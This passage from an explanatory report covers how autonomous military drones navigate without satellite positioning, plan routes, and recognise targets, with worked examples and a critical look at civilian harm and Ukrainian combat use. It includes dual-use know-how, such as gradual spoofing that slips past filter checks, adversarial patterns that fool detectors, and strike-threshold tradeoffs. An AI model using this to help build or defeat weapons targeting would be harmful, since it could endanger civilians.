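Werner and his colleagues used a related method. Their drone scanned its surroundings with a laser, built a small height map, and kept only steep edges of more than 5 metres, which mostly belong to buildings and trees. The software then looked for the same pattern of edges in public survey data. The estimated position was off by 11 metres or less on all six competition flights. On the worst flight, the correction reduced the error from 53 metres to 7. On two flights the measured error rose slightly (from 8 metres to 9, and from 9 to 11), but the odometry was already good on those flights, and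 the team had to reconstruct the drone's true position by hand, to within about 5 metres. In a separate test, they gave the software a starting position 32 metres from the real one. Once trees came into range, the error shrank to about 4 metres. Over open fields there was little to match, and the drone depended on its odometry.

Other teams in the competition compared camera images with satellite photographs, which proved very unreliable. Below 25 metres a camera sees walls and the sides of trees, while a satellite photographs roofs and treetops. From higher up the two views are more alike. *OrthoTrack* (2026) matched drone video to public aerial photographs and was off by 1.51 metres on a set of real flights where a camera-only system was off by 104. (The paper calls this accuracy "sub-metre", which its own figure contradicts.)

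Map matching becomes harder as the search area grows, because more places look alike. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (Terlizzi and Fathian, 2026) uses the shapes and arrangement of buildings instead of colours and textures. The software finds buildings in the images, joins neighbouring ones into triangles, and searches a database of building outlines for the same triangles between buildings of similar shape. Each match implies a position, and correct matches tend to imply the same one. On seven flights at about 100 metres, the software located the drone every time when the search area was about 254 square kilometres, and five times when it was about 452. The final errors were between 4 and 41 metres. This is accurate enough to bring a vehicle back to the right street after a long flight without satellites, but the method needs buildings,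 so it does not work over farmland or sea.

Map matching can work at night. Allen and Greeff used a thermal camera, sorted each image into classes such as building, road and tree, and aligned the boundaries between classes with a three-dimensional map made in daylight. Over 6.5 kilometres of night flight, the error was 2.18 metres. They did the matching after the flights, on a desktop graphics card. The software searched only within 30 metres in each direction of a rough starting estimate, so it could not recover a lost position. It failed where a single large building filled the view, along shorelines it had misclassified, and where vegetation had changed.

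Their daylight maps came from the same dates as the night flights, so the test gives little evidence of how well older maps would work. *VISTA* (2025) uses images from six flights over one forest over a year, during which leaves, shadows and snow drastically changed the view. *Beyond Matching to Tiles* (2026) reports that seasonal differences between drone and satellite images affected accuracy, and that the direction estimate was worse around a river, where there was little texture. Building outlines stay the same in winter, which favours Terlizzi and Fathian's approach, but a battlefield can change faster than the seasons, and shelling can remove the buildings.

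Snow and water affect both visual odometry and image matching, so a drone that uses both methods may lose them over the same lake and have to rely on its inertial sensors alone until it reaches the far shore.

### The Kalman filter

Each of these methods estimates the vehicle's position with a different error. Most navigation systems combine the estimates into a single position with a Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. The filter keeps an estimate x and its variance P, the square of the typical error. It repeats two steps.

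To predict, the filter moves the old estimate by the measured movement u, and adds the variance Q of that measurement:

x⁻ = x + u

P⁻ = P + Q

The minus sign marks values before correction. When a position fix z with variance R arrives, for example from a map match, the filter corrects the prediction:

K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R)

x = x⁻ + K(z − x⁻)

P = (1 − K)P⁻

The gain K, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the fix. The USAF Test Pilot School's *Navigation & State Estimation* describes it as a "trust factor".

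Suppose odometry puts a drone 1,000 metres along a road with a typical error of 30 metres, so the variance P⁻ is 900. A map match puts it at 1,040 metres with a typical error of 10 metres, so the variance R is 100. Then K = 900/1,000 = 0.9, and the new estimate is 1,000 + 0.9 × 40 = 1,036 metres. The new variance is 90, a typical error of 9.5 metres, slightly better than the map match alone. If the match had a typical error of 60 metres, K would be 0.2 and the new estimate would be 1,008 metres.

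A real filter tracks position, velocity and orientation together, often along with the sensors' own errors. The cycle is the same, but the letters now stand for lists and tables of numbers, as in the matrix form that *Navigation Algorithms* sets out. The filter also records which errors are correlated. If a position fix shows that the drone is further east than predicted, the filter can attribute part of the difference to a tilt or an accelerometer error and correct that too. A vehicle that has had good fixes until jamming starts therefore has better-calibrated sensors when it begins to drift.

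The filter also gives some protection against spoofing. The difference z − x⁻ should rarely be much larger than the square root of P⁻ + R, which is about 32 metres in the first example, so the software can discard a fix that suddenly jumps by 500 metres. A patient attacker can stay under the limit by shifting the false position a little at a time, since each accepted fix helps the next one pass. The test also weakens as the vehicle drifts, because P⁻ grows and larger jumps pass.

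A filter's accuracy depends on the variances its designers give it. When map matching fails, it usually picks the wrong street rather than adding a few metres of error. If R describes only the small errors of correct matches, the filter moves the estimate to the wrong street and reports high confidence. Werner and his colleagues used a particle filter partly for this reason. It keeps many possible positions at once and drops those that fit the map badly. This postpones the choice between similar places until more evidence arrives, but requires more computation. When the possible positions formed several clusters, their software used the centre of the largest one.

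### Search space, cost and constraints

Once the software has estimated the vehicle's position, it can plan a route. The planner needs a search space, which contains all the states the vehicle could be in. For a slow ground robot, these may be squares on a map. For a fast aircraft, they must also include altitude, heading and speed, because it cannot turn on the spot. A cost function scores each possible route by distance, time, fuel or danger, and the planner looks for the route with the lowest score. Constraints such as a minimum turning radius, limited fuel or a geofence (a boundary the vehicle must not cross) rule out some routes altogether.

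Before the mission, people decide whether the planner treats each danger as a cost or a constraint. If flying over a hospital only adds to a route's cost, the planner will still choose that route if it saves enough fuel. A constraint rules out the route however much fuel it saves, but too many constraints may leave no route at all.

### A* and a route around danger

A* (pronounced "A star"), which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, searches a network of points joined by links. For each point n that it reaches it computes

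f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g is the cost of the best route found so far from the start to n, and h is an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. The search always continues from the point with the lowest f. If h never exceeds the true remaining cost, the first route that A* confirms is the cheapest in the network. The straight-line distance is a safe choice when each kilometre costs at least one unit, since no route can be shorter. With h = 0 the method still works but searches in all directions.

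For example, an unmanned ground vehicle may have to deliver supplies to a forward position, either over a bridge that the enemy often shells or through a wood. The planner gives each leg of a route a penalty of 1 per kilometre, plus a penalty based on the chance of losing the vehicle there. A* adds penalties, but chances of survival multiply along a route, so the planner takes the negative natural logarithm of each leg's chance of survival, which turns the multiplication into addition. It then multiplies the result by 100, so that a 1 percent risk of loss adds about the same penalty as one extra kilometre.

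| Leg | Length | Chance of loss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to bridge | 4 km | 2% | 4 + 2.0 = 6.0 |
| Bridge to goal | 4 km | 20% | 4 + 22.3 = 26.3 |
| Start to wood | 5 km | 1% | 5 + 1.0 = 6.0 |
| Wood to goal | 6 km | 3% | 6 + 3.0 = 9.0 |

The straight-line distance to the goal is 4 kilometres from the bridge and 5 from the wood, so A* begins with f = 6.0 + 4 = 10.0 for the bridge and 6.0 + 5 = 11.0 for the wood. It continues from the bridge first and reaches the goal with f = 32.3. The wood still has a lower f, so A* continues from there and reaches the goal with an f of about 15. No other point has a lower f, so the search ends and the vehicle goes through the wood. This route is 11 kilometres long instead of 8, but it reduces the chance of losing the vehicle from about 22 percent to 4 percent.

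The choice of route depends on the weight of 100. Below about 15, the planner chooses the bridge, so a commander with many cheap vehicles and an urgent delivery could reasonably take the shorter route. The choice also depends on the percentages, which are guesses about an enemy who moves. An enemy who works out how the planner chooses routes can lay mines in the wood. The calculation also treats the legs as independent, which would be wrong if a single observation post could see both. A* guarantees the route with the lowest total score for the numbers it receives, but that may not be the safest route on the ground.

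### Sampling planners and short-horizon control

A* becomes impractical when the search space has many dimensions. With 100 steps along each axis, a three-dimensional grid has a million cells. If the planner also tracks speed along each axis, again in 100 steps, the grid has a trillion.

Sampling planners avoid building the grid. The rapidly exploring random tree (RRT) picks a random state, finds the nearest point on a tree that starts at the vehicle, and extends the tree a short way towards the random state if nothing blocks it. After enough repetitions a branch usually reaches the goal, but the route tends to be crooked. RRT*, which Sertac Karaman and Emilio Frazzoli introduced in 2011, improves the tree as it grows. It connects each new point through whichever neighbour gives the best route from the start, then reconnects the other neighbours through the new point if that improves their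 routes.

The RRT* route approaches optimality as the number of samples goes to infinity, but a vehicle has to stop sampling after a fraction of a second, and this result does not bound how far from optimal the route is by then. The planner is particularly weak in narrow gaps because few random samples fall inside them. It also cannot prove that no route exists, since a search that finds none may only have needed more time.

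A route on a map is still not a set of commands to motors or rudders. Model predictive control deals with the next few seconds. It uses a model of how the vehicle responds to choose a sequence of commands u that minimises

J = Σ cost(xₖ, uₖ) + V(x_N)

over N short time steps, subject to limits on speed, turning and distance from obstacles. Here xₖ is the predicted state at step k, and V estimates the cost of getting from the end of the sequence to the goal. The controller carries out only the first command, measures where the vehicle actually went, and solves the problem again. A gust of wind or a newly detected tree enters the next solution a moment later.

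The short horizon keeps the calculation fast, but it can lead the vehicle into a dead end just beyond that horizon. Taking V from a planner that has searched the whole route guards against this, so the methods often work together. The winning drone in Bavaria used A* to find a path through a local map at most 60 metres across, which it updated ten times a second. Other software smoothed the path into a flyable curve, and a model predictive controller followed it. Werner and his colleagues found that the small map limited the drone's speed, because a vehicle must be able to stop or turn within its mapped area. The lower speed in turn limited the drone's range on one battery, even though its position estimate was still good.

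In 2017 the air force engineer Zhao Xu wrote that onboard flight controllers could already replan a route in real time during a mission and work around failed components, but he gave no test results.

### Learned planners

A learned planner uses a neural network trained on examples of good routes or by trial and error in simulation. The trained network takes about the same time for every decision, however cluttered the scene, and can turn a camera image into a steering command without building a map. It can also learn effects that are hard to write as equations, such as airflow around a drone at high speed. In 2023 Swift, a learned system from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 drone races against three human champions. It had practised the track in simulation and would have needed retraining for a new one.

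A neural network lacks the guarantees that A* and model predictive control offer. A* finds the best route in its graph if one exists, and a model predictive controller stays within its limits as long as its model is accurate and its optimisation has a solution. A neural network that avoided every obstacle in a million simulated flights may still hit a kind of obstacle that was missing from the simulations, such as a thin cable, and nobody can tell by inspecting the network which kinds those are.

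A neural network can assist a classical planner without removing all of the planner's guarantees. If the network supplies h, the estimate of remaining cost in A*, the search still checks every link against the map, so it will not return a route through a mapped wall. The route may no longer be the lowest-cost one, but if h never exceeds the true remaining cost by more than 10 percent, the route costs at most 10 percent more than the best one. In RRT*, a network can suggest where to sample, and keeping some samples random preserves the guarantee of eventually finding a route if one exists. If a network steers the vehicle directly, its commands need a separate safety check before they reach the motors.

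### Planning with an uncertain position

All these planners need a starting position, and a route that is safe from the estimated position may not be safe from the true one. The usual remedy is to keep further away from obstacles. If the position error is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, adding a margin of 3.09σ to the vehicle's half-width reduces the chance of hitting a given wall to about one in a thousand.

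A drone 2 metres wide flying midway between two buildings 40 metres apart has 19 metres to spare on each side. With σ = 5 metres, the required margin is 15.5 metres and the drone can pass. With σ = 10 metres, the margin is 30.9 metres and the planner must treat the gap as closed. The largest σ that lets the drone pass is about 6 metres. If odometry drifts by 2 percent of the distance flown, in the middle of the range that Allen and Greeff give, the drone reaches that limit about 300 metres after an accurate fix.

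The margin therefore has to vary during the flight. The planner has to use the filter's equations to predict how P will grow along each possible route, and widen the margin accordingly. A detour past recognisable buildings may then be better than a direct line over water, because it keeps the margin small enough for the aircraft to fit through later gaps. Small risks also add up, so fifty passages at one in a thousand each give a total risk of up to 5 percent.

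The wide margin applies to obstacles and boundaries that the vehicle knows only from a map. If the drone can measure its distance to a wall by laser, an error in its map position doesn't affect that distance, because the error shifts the drone and the wall equally. The drone in Bavaria avoided trees this way, using a local map centred on itself, and used its corrected map position only to decide the direction of the next waypoint. A geofence has no surface to measure, so to stay inside it the vehicle must keep further from the line as its position becomes less certain.

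A margin based on σ also assumes that errors are spread evenly, but in Allen and Greeff's night flights they were not. On one route, 27 of 489 position estimates were off by more than 5 metres, and 25 of those 27 came from three small areas. A margin based on a single σ for that route would be wider than necessary almost everywhere and too narrow in those three areas. The planner would do better with a map of where position fixes tend to fail. Even such a map would not help after a confident match to the wrong street, because the true error may then be hundreds of metres while P is small.

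Werner and his colleagues concluded that on long flights, the ability to recover from a poor position estimate matters more than keeping the error small at every moment. For a planner, this means keeping the vehicle within reach of places where it can find its position again, with enough battery to get there.

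## Target recognition

A vehicle that has reached the right area still has to find its target. An operator can do this by eye, or software can search the sensor images and report what it finds. A person who checks the reports may lose only a few seconds on a wrong one, but if the weapon acts on them directly, a wrong report can lead to an attack on the wrong object.

### From image to target

Each kind of sensor has different limits. A colour camera needs light. A thermal imager works at night because it records the heat that objects give off, but a parked truck can become hard to see once it cools to the temperature of the ground. Radar emits its own radio waves, so it works in darkness and through cloud, but the same vehicle can look quite different from another angle.

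Detection software finds the parts of an image that may contain an object of interest. Most current detectors are neural networks trained on thousands of images in which people had marked the objects. The network draws a box around each candidate and gives it a "confidence" score, usually between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 does not mean that the box has a 90 percent chance of being right.

Classification gives the object a type, such as tank, truck or car, and many networks detect and classify in one step. A network can only assign types it was trained on. If its training data included no combine harvesters, it may label one as the armoured vehicle it most resembles.

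Tracking links detections in successive frames, often with a Kalman filter that predicts where the object will appear next. It can also remove some random false alarms, such as those caused by flicker and sensor noise. Suppose the software mistakes a rock for a truck in 2 percent of frames, at random, and recognises a real truck in 95 percent. If the system accepts an object as a truck only after at least three reports in five frames, it will accept the rock about once in 13,000 tries and the real truck 99.9 percent of the time. But errors in real video are rarely random. Tracking doesn't remove many look-alikes, because a rock that looks like a truck in one frame usually looks like one in the next.

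The software then compares the score with a threshold and treats any object that scores above it as a target. People normally set the threshold before the mission, using test images.

### How often a report is right

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of real targets that the software reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of other objects that it reports as targets. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Software can have a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate and still be wrong in most of its reports, because precision also depends on how rare the targets are.

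Suppose a drone surveys 1,000 objects, of which 5 are targets. With a detection rate of 95 percent, the software reports 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 real targets on average. With a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, it also reports 0.02 × 995 = 19.9 objects that are not targets. Precision is 4.75 / (4.75 + 19.9) = 0.19, so about four in five reports are wrong.

The same calculation is easier to adapt in terms of odds:

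correct reports / false reports = (targets / other objects) × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

In the example, the odds that an object is a target start at 5 to 995. A report multiplies them by 95/2, or 47.5, raising them to roughly 1 to 4. For nine reports in ten to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05 percent, or one object in 1,900. If 200 of the 1,000 objects were targets, as might happen where an armoured unit has assembled, reports from the original software would be right 92 percent of the time.

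Five in 1,000 is a realistic figure for vehicles seen from the air. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, cut aerial photographs of Utah into squares 14 metres across. In their test set, 1,510 of 270,557 squares (5.6 per 1,000) contained a small vehicle. The vehicles were mostly ordinary cars, and military vehicles are rarer in most places.

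*Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (Panev, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to precision, the share of detections that are correct. Two general-purpose AI models marked vehicles in aerial photographs, and a person then checked every box. The person approved 65 percent of the boxes in Miami, 69 percent in the desert around Phoenix and 48 percent in industrial Los Angeles. The Miami figure was this low even though targets were not rare there, with more than four confirmed vehicles in the average image. Neither model had special training for aerial images, so purpose-built software should do better. The check did not cover vehicles the models missed.

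Researchers more often publish average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that summarises precision and detection rate across all thresholds. In AP50, a detection counts as correct only if the overlap between the predicted box and the true one is at least half of the total area they cover. Another common version, mAP, averages the results for that requirement and several stricter ones, so its scores are lower. A score of 50 on either does not mean that half the reports are correct, and neither gives the precision to expect where targets are rarer than in the test.

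### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold increases the number of targets found but adds false alarms. The table continues the example of 5 targets among 1,000 objects, assuming that the scores of targets and of other objects follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
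| Low | 99% | 6.7% | 4.9 | 66.5 | 7% |
| As in the example | 95% | 2% | 4.8 | 19.9 | 19% |
| High | 76% | 0.13% | 3.8 | 1.3 | 74% |
| Very high | 58% | 0.02% | 2.9 | 0.2 | 93% |

The low threshold may suit a system with a human in the loop. An operator who has time to check 71 reports, and does so instead of simply accepting them, will miss almost nothing. A weapon that attacked everything above the same threshold would make 66 or 67 mistaken attacks to hit five targets. The very high threshold avoids nearly all mistaken attacks but misses two targets in five.

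The best threshold therefore depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. A warship's crew under missile attack may accept false alarms, because one missed missile can sink the ship and few harmless objects fly towards it at a missile's speed. False alarms matter more for a drone over a village, because a strike on a family car is irreversible, whereas a missed vehicle may turn up again later.

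The bell curves probably overstate the software's performance at high thresholds. Real scenes contain objects that closely resemble targets, such as a tracked excavator seen from above. These can score as high as the targets, so raising the threshold discards targets along with look-alikes.

### Range, light and weather

Recognising an object takes more detail than detecting it. In 1958 John Johnson, who worked on night vision for the US Army, measured how fine a pattern of light and dark lines observers had to resolve across a vehicle's narrower side. For an even chance of success, they needed about one pair of lines to detect the vehicle, four to tell a tank from a truck, and a little over six to name the model. An observer who can just detect a vehicle at 4 kilometres would have to approach to about 1 kilometre to recognise its type and 600 metres to name the model. Neural networks have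 different thresholds, but they also need more pixels to classify an object than to detect it. Zooming in puts more pixels on the object but narrows the field of view, which slows the search.

Poor light can make detection from colour camera images fail completely. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested how well three detectors found people in photographs from two search-and-rescue datasets, which they altered to imitate smoke, dust, floods, rain, blur and low light. They set the detection thresholds on clear images and kept them fixed, as a crew would have to during a mission. When they cut the light to about a twentieth, comparable to a dim dusk, none of the detectors found anyone in either dataset. Changing the thresholds would not have helped, because average precision, which covers all thresholds, also collapsed. In 300 real night photographs, only 2 of 759 people were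 detected.

Other conditions reduced detection less, and their effects were hard to predict from how the image looked. On one dataset, the detectors lost at most 11 percent of their detections in simulated rain. Simulated smoke and dust reduced image contrast almost equally, yet one detector still found 39 percent of the people through the smoke and only 6 percent through the dust. Training on moderately dark images recovered some detections in darker simulated images but did not help with the real night photographs.

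*AegisBench* is a preprint about rescue work, and a thermal imager would probably have done better at night. Its most important finding for weapons is that the detector gives no warning when it misses people. An operator can see a misplaced box, but an image without boxes looks the same whether the area is empty or the detector has missed everyone in it. If software has to check for bystanders before a strike, "no people detected" is weak evidence that nobody is there, especially in the dark.

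Training detectors on images of bad weather does help. In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026), detectors trained only on clear images missed sharply more drones as simulated fog thickened, while those also trained on foggy images degraded much more gradually. Developers who rely on standard tests may not notice poor performance in fog, because well-known video datasets for detecting drones from the ground were recorded in clear weather, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) notes.

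### Unfamiliar scenes

A detector can also fail in good visibility if the place or the viewpoint differs from its training images. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO trained a vehicle detector on thermal images from three drone datasets. Its mean average precision (mAP) was 63.3 on new images from those datasets and 50.8 on a fourth dataset, Kust4K, which has a similar viewpoint. It was only 25.6 on a fifth, VTUAV, which was filmed from 5 to 20 metres up instead of mostly 40 to 120.

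Some datasets are harder than others, so a fairer way to measure the effect of unfamiliar scenes is to compare scores on the same test images before and after the detector has trained on similar ones. When Eker and colleagues added real thermal images from the two new datasets to the training, the scores rose to 67.5 on Kust4K and 52.3 on VTUAV. Unfamiliarity had therefore lowered the scores by about 17 and 27 points, respectively.

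An army may not have thermal images of the place where it is about to fight. Eker and colleagues tried substitutes made from ordinary colour photographs of the new scenes. Simply converting these to grey raised the scores to 59.3 and 33.7, which suggests that much of the difficulty came from new viewpoints, backgrounds and object sizes rather than from how vehicles look in thermal images. Artificial thermal images helped more, and the best mixtures of grey and artificial thermal images reached 62.4 and 41.6. Both substitutes still require photographs of the scenes, which are easier to collect over a nearly static front line than ahead of a rapid advance.

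Fang and colleagues found similar limits with ordinary photographs. They trained detectors on images of New Zealand or from an international collection, then tested them on finding cars in Utah at the same image resolution. AP50 ranged from 50.4 to 71.4, depending on the detector and the training images. General detectors built to find any object a user names scored only 8.7 to 17.9. After the team added artificial images of Utah, its detectors scored 67.1 to 75.7.

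Some kinds of scene are difficult for many detectors. Panev and colleagues generated 5,453 artificial aerial images of nine kinds of scene and used them to test three detectors, each trained on three different datasets. All nine combinations of detector and dataset scored below their own average in urban scenes, where a false alarm is most likely to be a civilian vehicle, and seven did so in industrial scenes. The consistency of these results is more notable than the size of the gaps, because the team counted any shortfall of more than one percentage point as a weakness. Adding small sets of real photographs from the weak scenes improved eight of the nine combinations, by up to 13 points.

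Radar recognition software can score well on a test by recognizing the ground where each vehicle stood rather than the vehicle itself. Developers have used MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten military vehicles, for more than 25 years. Deep networks now identify about 99 percent of its vehicles correctly under the standard test conditions, according to *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026). But the survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) warned that the backgrounds in MSTAR are so closely related that software can achieve high recognition rates even when the vehicle is missing from the picture.

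*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduces a harder radar dataset, with 40 types of civilian vehicle that are not always in the centre of the image. In one of its official tests, networks trained on simple scenes have very low accuracy on cluttered ones. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* reports that accuracy also depends on how close the nearest training angle is to the test angle, not on how many angles the training covered. More images of an enemy vehicle therefore add little if they all show it from the same side.

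Few published tests use combat footage. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga et al., 2026), also from TNO, tested how well a general-purpose AI model could sort 289 images of vehicles from three public videos from Ukraine into broad types, such as military truck, armoured personnel carrier or self-propelled artillery. The model was right for 81 percent of the images from one video, 88 percent from another and 45 percent from the third, and the team attributed the variation to video quality. The model had no special training for the task, so military software might do better. But each image was already cropped to a vehicle, so the model did not have to find the vehicles or reject anything else.

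### Camouflage, decoys and adversarial patterns

An enemy can also cause recognition errors on purpose. Camouflage lowers a real target's score by breaking up its outline or hiding its heat, and a decoy is a worthless object that gets a high score. Decoys work on people as well as software. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles, according to Ukrainian officials. Russian drones had spotted the copies and relayed their positions.

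Decoys undo the benefit of the high threshold, which gave a precision of 74 percent in the table. If the enemy adds 20 decoys that the software cannot tell from real targets, the software will report about 15 of them alongside the 3.8 real ones, and precision will fall back to 19 percent. Changing the threshold cannot separate objects with the same scores, so the attacker needs different evidence, such as engine heat, a radio signal, or tracks that show the object has moved.

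Adversarial patterns exploit the way a neural network processes an image. They need not resemble or conceal anything, and a person may see only odd stickers. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The targeted network misclassified the sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8 percent of video frames from a moving car. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022), Andrew Du, Bo Chen and colleagues showed that printed patterns on or near parked cars could make an aerial image detector much less effective.

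It is less clear how well adversarial patterns would work in war. Researchers usually design them against a network they can study, while an enemy's software is secret and may change with the next update. Distance, lighting and viewing angle weaken the effect, and a pattern made for a colour camera may not affect a thermal imager. An operator who looks at the image can still recognise the stop sign or the car. Human approval is therefore a better safeguard against these patterns than against good decoys, which look right to people too.

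### Recognising an object and judging an attack

Even if software identifies every object correctly, the type of object alone does not determine whether an attack would be lawful. The main treaty rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Attackers may attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. People who surrender or are incapacitated by wounds are protected. An attack on a legitimate target is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

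An object's shape shows little about whether attacking it would be lawful. The same model of truck may carry shells or flour. A tank is a military objective by nature, but its crew may be surrendering. A bridge may be worth destroying in the morning but useless to the enemy by the afternoon, after the last column has crossed. Software can supply some facts, such as the number of people visible near a vehicle, but it cannot determine the military advantage of an attack from an image, because that depends on the commander's plan and on what the rest of the force is doing.

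For some targets, people can do most of the work of judging whether they are military objectives in advance. Civilians do not operate air-defence radars, so a weapon such as the Harpy that correctly recognises an enemy radar's signal has probably found a military objective. Incoming missiles are an even clearer case. But a radar may stand next to a clinic, which the weapon cannot detect from the radar's signal. Recognition is much less useful for trucks, buildings and people, whose status depends on their use or behaviour.

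A Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 illustrates the difference. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, reports that operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres behind the front. The drones had no radio link to the operators. One drone's software selected a target, most likely the propane tanks it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three people sheltering nearby.

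Investigators recovered the onboard computers and could read the unencrypted software, so the account is not based only on video of the attack, although "most likely" leaves some doubt about the chosen target. If the account is right, the software may have recognised its target perfectly. Propane tanks at a petrol station are normally civilian objects, and they become military objectives only if they meet the treaty's test, for example because the station supplies an army. The drone could not determine this from the shape of a tank. Correct recognition also would not have protected the people nearby.

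### Last-mile autonomy in Ukraine

Most Ukrainian and Russian drones with machine vision have only last-mile autonomy, so an operator designates the target before the software takes over. Both sides now use this kind of autonomy routinely, according to Hindustan Times. The software can lose a target vehicle that disappears behind trees or passes close to a similar one.

In September 2026 Ukraine tested such guidance from seven companies on moving vehicles, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* (Brave1 is the government's defence technology cluster). Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it after the pilot let go of the controls. To pass, a company had to hit the vehicle at least twice in up to three attempts. Six of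 the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

The ministry and Brave1 ran the trial themselves and published only how many companies passed, not the number of hits or misses. Three attempts are also too few to establish a reliable hit rate. But the trial shows that several manufacturers can now build a drone that follows a moving vehicle from half a kilometre away and hits it without a pilot steering. This helps against jamming, which tends to get worse as a drone descends towards its target.

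The published accounts are less clear about who selected the vehicle. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) ("Brave1 describes how it tests drone guidance onto moving ground targets") repeats Brave1's statement that the drone had to acquire the target "independently". Both the ministry and LB.ua add that a human decides on the use of force. The two statements are compatible if a person had approved an attack on that vehicle before launch. Neither account mentions other vehicles, decoys or civilians on the range. If the vehicle was the only possible target, the drone could miss it but could not select a wrong one, so the results don't measure precision.

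The ministry also says that successful strikes with AI guidance have risen tenfold since the start of the year, but it gives neither the starting figure nor the number of attempts. If its count is right, the rise is good evidence that use has grown, but it does not show that each drone has become more accurate, because ten times as many drones with the same guidance could also produce it. Such growth would be unsurprising, since according to LB.ua more than 200 companies in the country make drones with AI and the state's online marketplace for military units lists 46 AI products.

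Hindustan Times reports that The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian manufacturer, sells a guidance module from $150. The company says the module adds 10 to 20 percent to the cost of a drone and raises hit rates two to five times, but the claim comes without independent measurements. A hit rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so a fivefold increase is possible only for drones that previously hit their targets at most 20 percent of the time, for example under heavy jamming. If the module only doubled the hit rate and added 20 percent to the cost of a drone, each hit would still cost 40 percent less.

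All these figures count hits on a target that the drone was supposed to attack, so they measure tracking and steering. If an operator marks a civilian van by mistake, better guidance only makes the drone more likely to hit it.

Ukraine also has drones that do more of the target selection themselves. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, cites analysts who say that Hornet drones can identify and track targets by themselves after being launched towards a general area, which may be more than 100 miles away. Nick Brown of the defence intelligence company Janes said that the system was trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian military equipment. So much footage from the same war should reduce the problem of unfamiliar scenes, but civilian lorries use the same supply roads as military vehicles. To judge how well the Hornet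 selects targets, an investigator would need to know how many of the vehicles it attacked were military and how many civilian vehicles it left alone.

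## How navigation, recognition and planning work together

Navigation, recognition and planning each need results from the others. A planner needs a starting position, and a detection is of little use until the software can place the object on a map. The software that joins these functions usually has four parts. A shared world model stores where the vehicle is, what it has detected and where it must not go. A mission manager uses that model to choose the next behaviour, such as flying to an area, searching it or returning home. A planner turns the chosen behaviour into a route, and a flight or drive controller turns the route into commands to motors, rudders or wheels.

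The parts run at different rates. The table gives typical orders of magnitude for a small drone, including the position filter and the recognition software that feed the shared picture.

| Part | How often it runs | What it passes on | Uncertainty attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position filter | 100 times a second or more | Position, velocity, orientation | Variance of each |
| Recognition software | A few to 30 times a second | Boxes and types of object | A score for each type |
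| Shared picture | Whenever new data arrive | Objects with map positions | Position error, score, age of the sighting |
| Mission manager | A few times a second | The current behaviour | Usually none |
| Planner | One to ten times a second | A route with speeds | A safety margin |
| Controller | Hundreds of times a second | Motor commands | How far the vehicle strays from the route |

The slower parts always work with slightly old information. If recognition takes 0.2 seconds and the drone flies at 25 metres per second, the drone has moved 5 metres by the time the result arrives. Each message therefore needs a time stamp, and the shared picture has to use the drone's position from when the camera took the image.

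Many mission managers are state machines. The vehicle is always in one state from a fixed list, such as transit, search or return, and rules determine when it changes to another. Four states allow at most 12 different changes, but 12 states allow up to 132, so designers can easily overlook one that matters.

A behaviour tree arranges the same behaviours by priority. Several times a second, the software works through the tree from the top, and each branch returns success, failure or "still running". If the check for enough battery power fails, the software switches to the branch for returning home, whatever the vehicle was doing. In *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2018), Michele Colledanchise and Petter Ögren compare the changes in a state machine to the "go to" statements of early programming languages, which jump to another part of a program with no automatic return. A branch of a tree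 always returns a result to the branch above it, so engineers can add or remove branches without rewriting the rest.

In a weapon with a human in the loop, the mission manager requires a person's approval. The owner could remove that requirement without changing the navigation or recognition software.

A mission manager can respond sensibly only to situations that its designers considered. Lv, Ran and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on mixed aircraft teams in *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle intelligent cooperation* and found very little on handling unexpected events, although these events are common and strongly affect performance.

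### One reconnaissance flight

Suppose an army sends an unarmed drone to look for a rocket launcher in a valley. People give the drone a search area, a boundary it must not cross, the type of vehicle to look for and a latest return time. An operator will examine whatever the drone finds.

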